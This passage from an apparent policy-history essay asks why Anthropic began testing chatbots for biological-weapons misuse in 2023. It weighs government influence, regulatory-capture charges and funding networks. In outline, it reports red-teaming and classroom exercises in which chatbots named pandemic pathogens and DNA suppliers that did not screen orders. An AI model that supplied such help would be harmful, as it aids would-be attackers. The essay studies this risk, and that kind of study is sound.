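The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic itself. The day after the hearing, it wrote that national security was "an area that governments are naturally familiar with", so governments and AI companies could work together on it. It also called biology a "test project" for a red-teaming method it wanted to use on many subjects. The company thought the same methods would help with risks that seemed further away, such as models that deceive people.

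Amodei had told the senators that long-term risks were hard to approach through policy because they were abstract and distant, and that it might be best to start with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". On this view, work on the risk of biological weapons would help companies and governments learn to test dangerous models before models became harder to control.

Both statements date from the end of the study, a few days after the White House announced commitments that Anthropic said it had been "pleased to advocate for". By then the company was trying to persuade officials to do more, and it naturally stressed the reasons that would appeal to them, which may not have been its reasons in February.

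If Anthropic chose biology with government officials in mind, it might have expected them to demand tests for biological misuse and wanted to have results ready. In that case, its start would not be independent. Or it might have wanted officials to take dangerous AI seriously and picked a danger they already understood. Its start would then still count as independent, because it was trying to create a demand rather than meet one. Anthropic's statements fit the second possibility better. It wrote about governments as partners with relevant expertise, and Amodei told the senators that private action was not enough and that the biological risk required "a systemic policy response".

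Choosing a subject that governments understood would have given them some influence over the result, even without a request from any official. States had spent decades preparing for biological attacks, and Anthropic might have begun with a different risk if they had not.

The remark about practice also makes it less clear that biology was Anthropic's top priority. Amodei put biology near the top of the risks he wanted tested soon. He may have worried more about losing control of AI in the long run, and he had signed a public statement about that danger. But he also said directly that he put biology early because the risk was both imminent and severe, and the study had persuaded him that it was close. Anthropic could have studied biology both because the risk was serious and because the work would be useful elsewhere.

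On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic began its biology study independently. The work came early, accounts of it mention no request, and the politicians whose interests are on record were mostly asking for something else.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have offered a less flattering explanation, regulatory capture, in which an industry or one company in it gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. They argue that a leading AI company frightens the government into passing strict rules. The company can afford to comply, but startups and developers of free models cannot, so it ends up with fewer competitors. If this were Anthropic's plan, its biology study would be a way of using governments against rivals, rather than a response to governments or an act of concern.

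The worry took a milder form at the 2023 hearing. Blumenthal wanted a new agency for AI, but warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate". As a safeguard, he proposed letting people sue AI companies directly. Hawley was more concerned about a few companies controlling the technology, and he pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic. The press had put the stake at $300 million and at least 10 per cent of the company, which Amodei agreed was broadly correct. In the exchanges about capture and ownership, neither senator accused him of exaggerating the biological danger. Blumenthal had earlier described the witnesses' views on the risks as objective and based on facts.

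A harsher critic could still find support in Amodei's proposals. He suggested that Congress could require safety tests for "all models" and proposed no exemption for small companies. He also warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Rules against releasing such models would have hurt companies that gave them away and helped companies that sold access, such as Anthropic.

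But the other two witnesses, both academics with no product to protect, asked for rules at least as strict. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal called for licences and said that governments could stop the release of more large models for others to adapt. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, called for a power to recall any system that helped terrorists build biological weapons. Their support shows that Amodei's proposals also appealed to people outside companies in Anthropic's position, though it doesn't prove that his motives were pure.

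The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

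Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He did not name Sacks, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) connected the statement to Sacks's criticism. Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that he preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

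The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold, so the company had backed a law that would apply to it but not to small firms. The exemption is a weaker answer for 2023, when Amodei had suggested tests for all models. It also has little bearing on Anthropic's most important competitors, since a company with revenue below $500 million is unlikely to be training a rival to Anthropic's best models.

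Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that the investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks had repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn accepted that large companies probably find rules easier to follow, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite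 its food safety rules.

Kahn's example concerns the effects of regulation, but the charge against Anthropic is about its intentions. A rule may help large companies even if nobody designed it to, and a company may lobby for its own advantage and fail. Sacks was also complaining about AI regulation in general. To extend his charge to the biology study, a critic would have to show that in early 2023 Anthropic was already planning to use the results against competitors, or at least expected the results to hurt them. Sacks had interests too, since venture capitalists make their money from startups and the administration he served wanted fewer rules for AI.

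### Anthropic's explanation in 2025

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* appeared in September 2025, more than a month before Sacks's post, so it was not a reply to him. Anthropic gave two main reasons for singling out biology. The first was that a virus can spread far beyond its original target, which makes the possible harm unusually severe. The second was that the materials and equipment for biological work had become cheaper and easier to obtain, so a lack of knowledge mattered more as a barrier. The company described a biological attack as unlikely but potentially very damaging, and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

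Anthropic later had some of the comparisons that were missing in 2023. In controlled trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the group with Claude Opus 4, one of the company's newest models, scored much higher than the group with only the internet. Anthropic had released that model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. This happened roughly when Amodei had forecast, but Anthropic was judging its own forecast, and the trials didn't test whether participants could carry out their plans.

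A 2024 laboratory test gave a less alarming result. Eight people attempted basic biology tasks, some with Claude and others with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many specialists believed. That would make knowledge from a chatbot more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such a small, simple test can't support much of a conclusion in either direction, and it was helping to pay for a larger study.

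The 2025 explanation is better evidence of why Anthropic kept prioritising biology than of why it first chose it. Anthropic wrote it two and a half years after approaching Gryphon, with test results it had lacked then. Both the 2023 and 2025 accounts mention severity, but only the 2023 account mentions biology as practice for later risks. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have left out a reason that would not have helped convince sceptics of the danger.

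### Evidence that would separate concern from strategy

A company would warn the public about biological weapons whether it was worried or calculating, so warnings alone can't establish its motive. Establishing that requires evidence of conduct that one motive would explain much better than the other.

In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days after a trial suggested it might help terrorists make biological weapons, according to a TIME investigation relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet. Staff reviewed the results for hours and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Ten days is a short delay, but a company that cared only about influencing legislators would have had little reason to accept it. The episode also shows a biology result affecting a release, which OpenAI had not described in its GPT-4 system card. But this is evidence about 2025, when Anthropic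 had public safety policies to live up to.

Private statements can also help show whether the warnings were sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people building AI spoke of such dangers in public, but more carefully than in private. If the warnings were only a tactic, one would expect more alarm in public. This evidence is limited, however, because anyone who confides in a journalist knows that the remark may be published.

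Anthropic has also reported findings that weaken its case, which a company bent on causing fear could have left out. One came from the eight-person laboratory test. In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, including requests for help with research on making dangerous viruses more infectious. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described scientists using the models to develop biological weapons. But according to Common Dreams, Anthropic had said that it found no concrete case of a scientist with harmful intentions, and that the work might have been legitimate research into vaccines or cures.

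Anthropic's support for regulation is a less useful test of its concern. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that leading developers be required to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, admit outside evaluators and answer to the government. Its defenders can point out that these duties would fall on Anthropic itself, but Sacks could answer that the company can afford them. Supporting a rule that would cost Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google, or opposing one that would mainly hurt its rivals, would be stronger evidence of concern.

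The most useful evidence about Anthropic's choice in early 2023 would be records from that time. Internal plans might show which other risks the company considered and why it preferred biology. Comparisons of the likely harm and of what the models could already do would point to concern, while discussion of which risk would impress legislators or which rules would burden competitors would point to strategy. The records might well contain both. The first messages to Gryphon would show how Anthropic described the purpose of the work before it had results to promote. Notes of any meetings with officials before February 2023 would show whether the company had reason to expect a government to ask for the work.

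## Concern about AI and biological weapons in government before mid-2023

Some government bodies linked AI to chemical and biological weapons before OpenAI or Anthropic tested a chatbot for such risks. A Swiss state laboratory raised the misuse of drug-design software with a company in about 2021, and an American commission warned that year that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen. OpenAI did not begin recruiting its testers until August 2022, and Anthropic started later. These dates give some support to the view that governments led, but officials were mostly thinking about software that designs molecules or pathogens, and they rarely asked AI companies to act.

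### A question from a Swiss laboratory

Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a three-day meeting where scientists and disarmament experts discuss research that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. They also consider what this research means for export controls, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026).

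Before one of these conferences, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how its technology could be misused. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduced the 2022 article about the exercise that he published with Fabio Urbina and two others. They wrote that the thought that their models might help someone cause harm "had never previously struck us", even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

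To prepare the talk, the company tested whether its software for finding medicines could find poisons instead. Within hours the software had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. Nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computer methods in drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but did not establish whether the new molecules were toxic.

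The Swiss government prompted this work fairly directly. It set up the conference series, and a state institute, Spiez Laboratory, invited the company, which had not thought about the question until then. The laboratory asked because it tracked how new science might affect the weapons treaties. Ekins also noted that the laboratory reviewed and approved the article before submission.

But Spiez only asked for a talk, and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals itself decided to run an experiment. The company was not a frontier lab, and the known weapons its software found were chemical, so the exercise is only indirect evidence of concern about pathogens.

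The article soon reached the American government. Ekins listed the people who took a professional interest in it, starting with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council in March 2022. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, invited the company to present in August, and the FBI telephoned. According to the list, White House staff were in touch with a company about the misuse of AI five months before OpenAI began recruiting, though it doesn't include what anyone said.

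The press covered the article widely, and The Verge had reported on it by 17 March 2022, so OpenAI's staff could easily have seen it before they chose what to test. If they did, the Swiss question would have played an indirect part in the first weapons tests of GPT-4, although a news article puts much less pressure on a company than a request from an official.

### The 2021 commission and the biodefence strategy

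*Defending America in the AI Era*, by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, warns more directly about biology. The commission, an advisory body whose members included appointees of Congress, published its final report in 2021. It listed five threats that rivals were using or would soon use against the United States. The fifth was AI-enabled biotechnology, which might allow someone to engineer a pathogen to be especially lethal or to affect people with a particular genetic profile.

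The commission was thinking mostly of rival states, above all China, and of the large collections of genetic data held by BGI, a Chinese genomics company. It also cited COVID-19 as a reminder of what a contagious pathogen could do. In October 2020, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, had quoted a similar warning from the commission's executive director about "a pathogen engineered for lethality and deployed as a weapon". The quoted sentence did not mention AI. The commission's reasons for worrying about biology thus had nothing to do with chatbots.

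The commission addressed its biology requests only to the government. It wanted a broader National Biodefense Strategy that covered issues such as the malicious use of genetic data, and it wanted officials to warn the public about BGI. On foreign disinformation, by contrast, it called for closer cooperation with social media firms, which it noted had taken the leading role. The commission also recommended red teams to find weaknesses in AI systems that an enemy might exploit, but it did not suggest using them to learn what a model could tell someone about pathogens.

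The White House published a revised strategy on 18 October 2022. The original dates from September 2018, according to *National Biodefense Strategy*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The commission's influence on the revision is hard to see. In its section on threats, the *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) states that synthetic biology and other advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop and use, but mentions neither AI nor the malicious use of genetic data. COVID-19 appears throughout the opening pages and is a likelier reason for the revision.

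Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House predicted that advances in the life sciences would lower the technical hurdles to acquiring biological weapons and give more people the relevant skills. People later had very similar fears about chatbots. Officials already thought technology could help an unskilled attacker, but they had biotechnology in mind.

President Biden signed a memorandum to carry out the strategy. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the memorandum put the National Security Advisor in charge of overseeing biodefence and required departments to prioritize biodefence in their budgets and intelligence agencies to track biological threats.

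### Representative Eshoo's letter

Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman who represented part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the Office of Science and Technology Policy on the day the strategy came out. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* (2022), a summary by a legal news service, reported that she urged them to address the biosecurity risks of dual-use AI.

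Eshoo meant drug-design models. She warned that someone could easily redirect them to design lethal molecules, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had shown in the article published that spring. The article was probably her source, directly or through the press. If so, she was using a result about chemical weapons to argue for action on biosecurity. A year later, Kuiken, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, similarly cited the exercise in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (2023) to illustrate concerns about AI in biology.

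The letter is also the earliest of these documents to connect biosecurity with how developers release their models. Eshoo had written before about Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and she repeated her point that releasing AI models without safeguards can lead to real harm. Her request went to two White House offices, one of which had been in touch with the drug-design company since March, though a developer could have read her point about safeguards as a warning. The clearest follow-up was a bill she introduced herself the following year.

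### Matheny's three appearances before Congress

Jason Matheny, who had served on the 2021 commission, spoke to three congressional committees in less than two months and described the danger differently each time.

On 28 February 2023, Matheny told the House intelligence committee that two threats to the country deserved more attention, synthetic biology and AI (Matheny 2023, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). He said synthetic biology could allow a state, a group or even one person to construct new viruses that might kill millions, and AI could produce cyber weapons and disinformation. He did not connect AI to the viruses. All six of his requests concerned the intelligence agencies. He wanted them to follow both technologies more closely and to give security clearances to hundreds of private-sector experts.

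Eight days later, Matheny told the Senate homeland security committee that the dangers of AI itself included the design of biological weapons. Since he also commented on drafts of OpenAI's system card, he might have learned something from the company in between, but his answers at the hearing make this less likely. According to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his example was AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. He feared that states with fewer scruples than democracies, and he named China, would use such tools to develop new pathogens. The 2021 commission had already said much the same, so he did not need to learn of the danger from OpenAI.

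Matheny also said that day that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could write computer code and might put advanced cyberattacks within reach of many more people. He urged particular caution about releasing such models for anyone to download. He did not mention biology in either answer, which is good evidence that even a well-informed adviser still mainly associated biological weapons with design tools.

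Senator Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, also raised the concern. He opened the hearing by discussing bias, false information, competition with China and the future of work. After Matheny described the threat from new pathogens, Peters asked how worried the country should be about AI systems that could find biological toxins or chemical warfare agents. He may have prepared the question before the hearing, since he mentioned that committee staff had interviewed all the witnesses. In his closing remarks, he said that AI could create "entirely new types of cyber and biological threats".

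His colleagues were less interested and asked about critical infrastructure, election propaganda, faked videos and the shortage of skilled workers. Richard Blumenthal, who would cite Anthropic's biological forecast in July, asked about algorithms that push harmful content to children. When Matheny warned him about releasing language models openly, Blumenthal replied that open-sourcing was one way to achieve transparency.

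Matheny (2023) proposed obligations for AI companies in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written statement dated 19 April for a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He wanted the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and finished models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for a cluster and 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for a model. He also wanted the department's contracts to require AI developers to check who their customers were and protect their models from theft.

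These proposals would have applied directly to frontier labs, and Matheny said he wanted to keep advanced AI out of the hands of bad actors. But he did not mention biology in the statement, and his plan would not have required a company that reported a training run to test whether the model could help with a biological attack.

### The bills of mid-2023

According to Kuiken, three bills in Congress dealt specifically with AI and biological threats: H.R. 4704 in the House, and S. 2399 and S. 2346 in the Senate. None had become law when he wrote in November 2023.

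Eshoo introduced hers with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican. In a statement reproduced by Vote Smart, a website that collects politicians' speeches and votes, she warned that people could use AI to design lethal biological agents or bring back some of the worst pathogens in history. She said the legislation would ensure that Congress understood the new threats and would prepare the country for future health emergencies. By the time she and Crenshaw proposed that the government study the danger, OpenAI had published its own tests and Anthropic was close to finishing its study.

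Eshoo also supported rules for companies that supply DNA. She and Senator Ed Markey proposed a Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and Markey later said that the 2023 executive order had advanced measures from it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*. Synthesis screening would make an attack harder whether the attacker had used a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook, but it places no requirements on the companies that make chatbots.

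Congress has not since brought the subject under one law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes laboratory biosecurity as still governed by a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance, even after the White House released a new policy on high-risk research in July 2026.

### Whether any of this concerned chatbots

Someone who thinks the companies led could accept all these dates but object that officials were worried about something else. The table shows what kind of AI each person or body connected with biological or chemical weapons, and who would have had to act.

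| Date | Source | Kind of AI | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Swiss conference invitation | Drug-design software | A drug-design company, by giving a talk |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | AI used in biotechnology | Federal government |
| October 2022 | White House biodefence strategy | None in the section on threats | Federal departments |
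| October 2022 | Eshoo's letter | Drug-design models | Two White House offices |
| 28 February 2023 | Matheny | None, with AI as a separate threat | Intelligence agencies |
| 8 March 2023 | Matheny | Tools such as AlphaFold | National security agencies |
| 19 April 2023 | Matheny | None, with reporting rules for large models | Defense Department, and companies under its rules |
| Mid-2023 | Eshoo's bill | AI that could design pathogens | Federal government |

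The objection is largely right about the kind of AI. Nobody in the table linked chatbots to biological weapons, unless Eshoo had chatbots in mind when she spoke about AI in general in 2023. Design tools mainly help people who already know a good deal of biology, while OpenAI and Anthropic were asking whether a model could help people who did not. The two dangers call for different tests, and an official who worried about one might never have thought of the other.

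However, the distinction mattered less to politicians than to specialists. Eshoo moved easily from an image generator to drug design and then to AI as a whole. Intelligence officials were equally broad in their 2023 annual threat assessment. Kuiken quoted their view that AI and biotechnology were spreading "faster than companies and governments can shape norms". Officials who thought this broadly could have extended an existing worry to ChatGPT without much help, once they saw what it could do.

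The objection is strongest on what officials asked of companies. The Swiss institute is the only government body in the table that asked a company making AI models about weapons, and that company sold nothing like a chatbot. Even Matheny, who wanted companies to report their largest models, did not propose that they test those models for biological misuse.

### Whether officials were ready to act

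Defenders of the government's role can reply that officials' earlier concerns matter even if they did not mention chatbots. On this view, biodefence officials had long prepared for engineered pathogens, so they needed little persuasion to consider AI as well.

Events in October 2022 support this reply, since the National Security Advisor, whom Eshoo asked to deal with AI, was already responsible for biodefence. Someone at the White House had also contacted the drug-design company in the same month that its article made the news, and such a quick response suggests that the government was interested in the subject.

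But officials were better prepared to understand a warning than to do much about an AI model. Matheny told all three committees in early 2023 that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector and rarely used for national security. He was well placed to know from his time at the White House, although RAND might have benefited from more government research on assessing AI.

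In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) found that federal biosecurity frameworks still had no guidance for the problems specific to AI. They named bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and attributed the gap to the fact that most of the rules predated recent advances in AI. The institute was campaigning for new rules, so it had a motive to look for gaps, but the finding fits the 2022 strategy, where officials discussed the threat from biotechnology without bringing in AI.

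This limited readiness may explain the form that official proposals took. People who worked on biodefence already wanted more investment in it, better intelligence and tighter control over synthetic DNA, and they could now cite AI as another reason for all three. To decide what to ask of a company with a new chatbot, they would have needed to know what such a model could do, and in early 2023 the people testing this in detail were working for OpenAI and Anthropic.

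### From having a concern to directing it at companies

Who acted first therefore depends on the action. Government bodies publicly raised the concern that AI might contribute to biological weapons before the companies did, and the commission had its own reasons for doing so, but the companies were first to examine chatbots for that risk. For most of this period, the officials concerned were writing to one another rather than to anyone who could reduce the risk.

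By April 2023, Eshoo had connected biosecurity with the release of models without safeguards, and Matheny had proposed that the government make companies report their largest models. Neither had publicly combined the two ideas by telling chatbot developers to look for biological misuse before release.

An official could still have made the request privately. The White House's contact with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is known mainly because Ekins later put it on a slide, and a similar conversation with OpenAI might have left no public record.

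## Advisers and funders who worked with both companies and governments

The third answer to who led is that companies and officials both got their concern about biosecurity from the same advisers. Suppose a biosecurity specialist briefs an AI company in the autumn and a White House office in the winter. The company starts testing its model, and some months later the office writes a policy. Someone who knew only when the testing started and when the policy was written might conclude that the company had persuaded the White House, although the office would have written the same policy without the company.

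In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas tried to explain why such advisers can have so much influence. He described epistemic communities, networks of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a view of which policies would help. Haas argued that policymakers rely on these networks most when a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain. He was writing about governments, but an AI company with a new chatbot and little experience of biological weapons is in a similar position.

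Advisers could explain the turn to biosecurity in 2023 only if at least one of them dealt with both companies and governments early enough and passed on a concern about AI and biology in particular. Journalists have documented many links between advisers, companies and officials, but most of these links came too late or concerned another subject.

### Jason Matheny's career

Jason Matheny, the RAND president who testified to three congressional committees in early 2023, had the most links to both companies and governments. After directing the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit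 shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He then moved to RAND. In September 2023 he also became one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council took an interest in the drug-design experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in March 2022, when Matheny had responsibilities at both. Their interest was an early sign of official attention to AI and weapons, but there is no evidence that he prompted it.

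He left the White House two months before OpenAI began recruiting testers, and he later commented on drafts of its system card, so he could have carried the concern from officials to OpenAI. But he probably did not give the company the idea of testing a chatbot for biological misuse. As late as March 2023, his public warnings about language models concerned cyberattacks, not biology. If he advised OpenAI in 2022, he would more likely have told it to test whether its model could help with hacking.

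Matheny's seat on the trust suggests that Anthropic had come to value his judgement. It can't explain the company's choice of biology, because he took the seat about seven months after Gryphon Scientific began working with language model developers. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee".

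The documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act concern a different subject, how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan worked on AI policy and had a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to continue those restrictions. The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest, but acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

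Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction from nobody except Biden and his senior aides. The newspaper also sought a comment from Matheny through RAND, but printed none. The documents show how someone from CSET could shape federal AI policy from the inside, which makes a common source more plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone used this route to raise biological weapons.

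### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, provided much of this network's money. The foundation was financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the foundation, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

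The foundation gave RAND three gifts in 2023, which Matheny could spend at his discretion. He used one for a research fund and a training programme in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. He put another towards biosecurity research and training, according to Open Philanthropy. The third appears in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The table lists these gifts alongside payments to other organisations. Some of its details come from the grants directory Granted AI and the online reference work Longterm Wiki.

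| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Politico |
| 2019 | CSET, over five years | $55 million | Granted AI |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Politico |
| 2022 | First Horizon fellows, who worked in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million | Politico |
| March 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, over three years | $10 million | Longterm Wiki |
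| April 2023 | RAND, for technology policy | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $14 million | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND, for emerging technology | $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy |

Politico dated the biosecurity gift to May and put it at $10 million, but the foundation's page lists a higher amount. By the foundation's figures, RAND received $30 million in 2023.

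All of the 2023 payments came after OpenAI had begun testing GPT-4 and Gryphon had begun working with AI developers. They can help explain what RAND and Johns Hopkins did later that year, but not why the companies took an interest in biology. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

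The grant to OpenAI and the money for CSET came early enough to have had an influence. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the OpenAI grant was for work on AI safety and was not an investment, which leaves open whether anyone discussed pathogens. But the foundation ran programmes on both pandemics and advanced AI, and classed both as global catastrophic risks. People in its circle would have met specialists in each, and the idea that AI might help to start a pandemic would have come easily to them. This is a reason to expect some common influence on the companies, but it does not show who passed the idea to whom.

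### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. The fellowship it funded in 2022 became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico found that by October 2023, current and former Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

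RAND's staff also had access to Congress. Jeff Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House and followed him to RAND. In an email of 19 April 2023, Alstott wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, Hiday said, it was unfinished. In September, Alstott warned a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI, especially to biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

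Critics thought this gave one donor too much influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would focus on speculative dangers and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to both companies.

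Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also argued that rules for the most capable models would burden large companies and help startups. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", and that it valued ideological diversity. Hiday said that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings.

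The fellows' influence on the biological question is hard to detect. A spokesperson for Young said that the senator's biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focused on a biotechnology commission. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, so anything that person passed on would be evidence that a company informed Congress, not that the two shared a common source. When Blumenthal cited Anthropic's biological forecast in July 2023, he already had it from Amodei.

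A year later Senator Ted Cruz made a more partisan version of the charge in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship and asked for records of RAND's part in drafting the executive order. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter is mostly about disinformation and does not discuss biological weapons.

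By the end of 2023 the main organisations knew one another. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) brought together 51 people that November, including staff of six AI companies, the National Security Council and five federal departments. RAND, Gryphon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent people, and officials from Britain's Cabinet Office joined remotely.

### The research these advisers supplied

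In June 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others at MIT published an account of a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour the chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, described how someone could produce them, and identified DNA suppliers that did not screen orders. The journal Science reported on the exercise, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later called a "thought experiment". The exercise attracted attention because the students were beginners, the people officials feared a chatbot might help. But no comparison group used a search engine, and nobody tested whether the students could have done any of the work, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots added to what the students could already do.

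The same month, Sandbrink (2023) drew a distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that officials had mostly missed. He argued that chatbots would make existing biological weapons accessible to more people, while biological design tools would let skilled groups and states make worse weapons than had existed before. Combining the two could put the worst weapons within reach of many people. He thought chatbots needed urgent action, since design tools were still limited and their dangers less clear.

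Sandbrink, then at Oxford, supported his view of chatbots with the history of failed weapons programmes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a trained virologist but failed with biological agents, partly because its members lacked some basic knowledge. Sandbrink thought GPT-4 could have supplied some of that knowledge. He left open whether written advice could replace practical laboratory skill.

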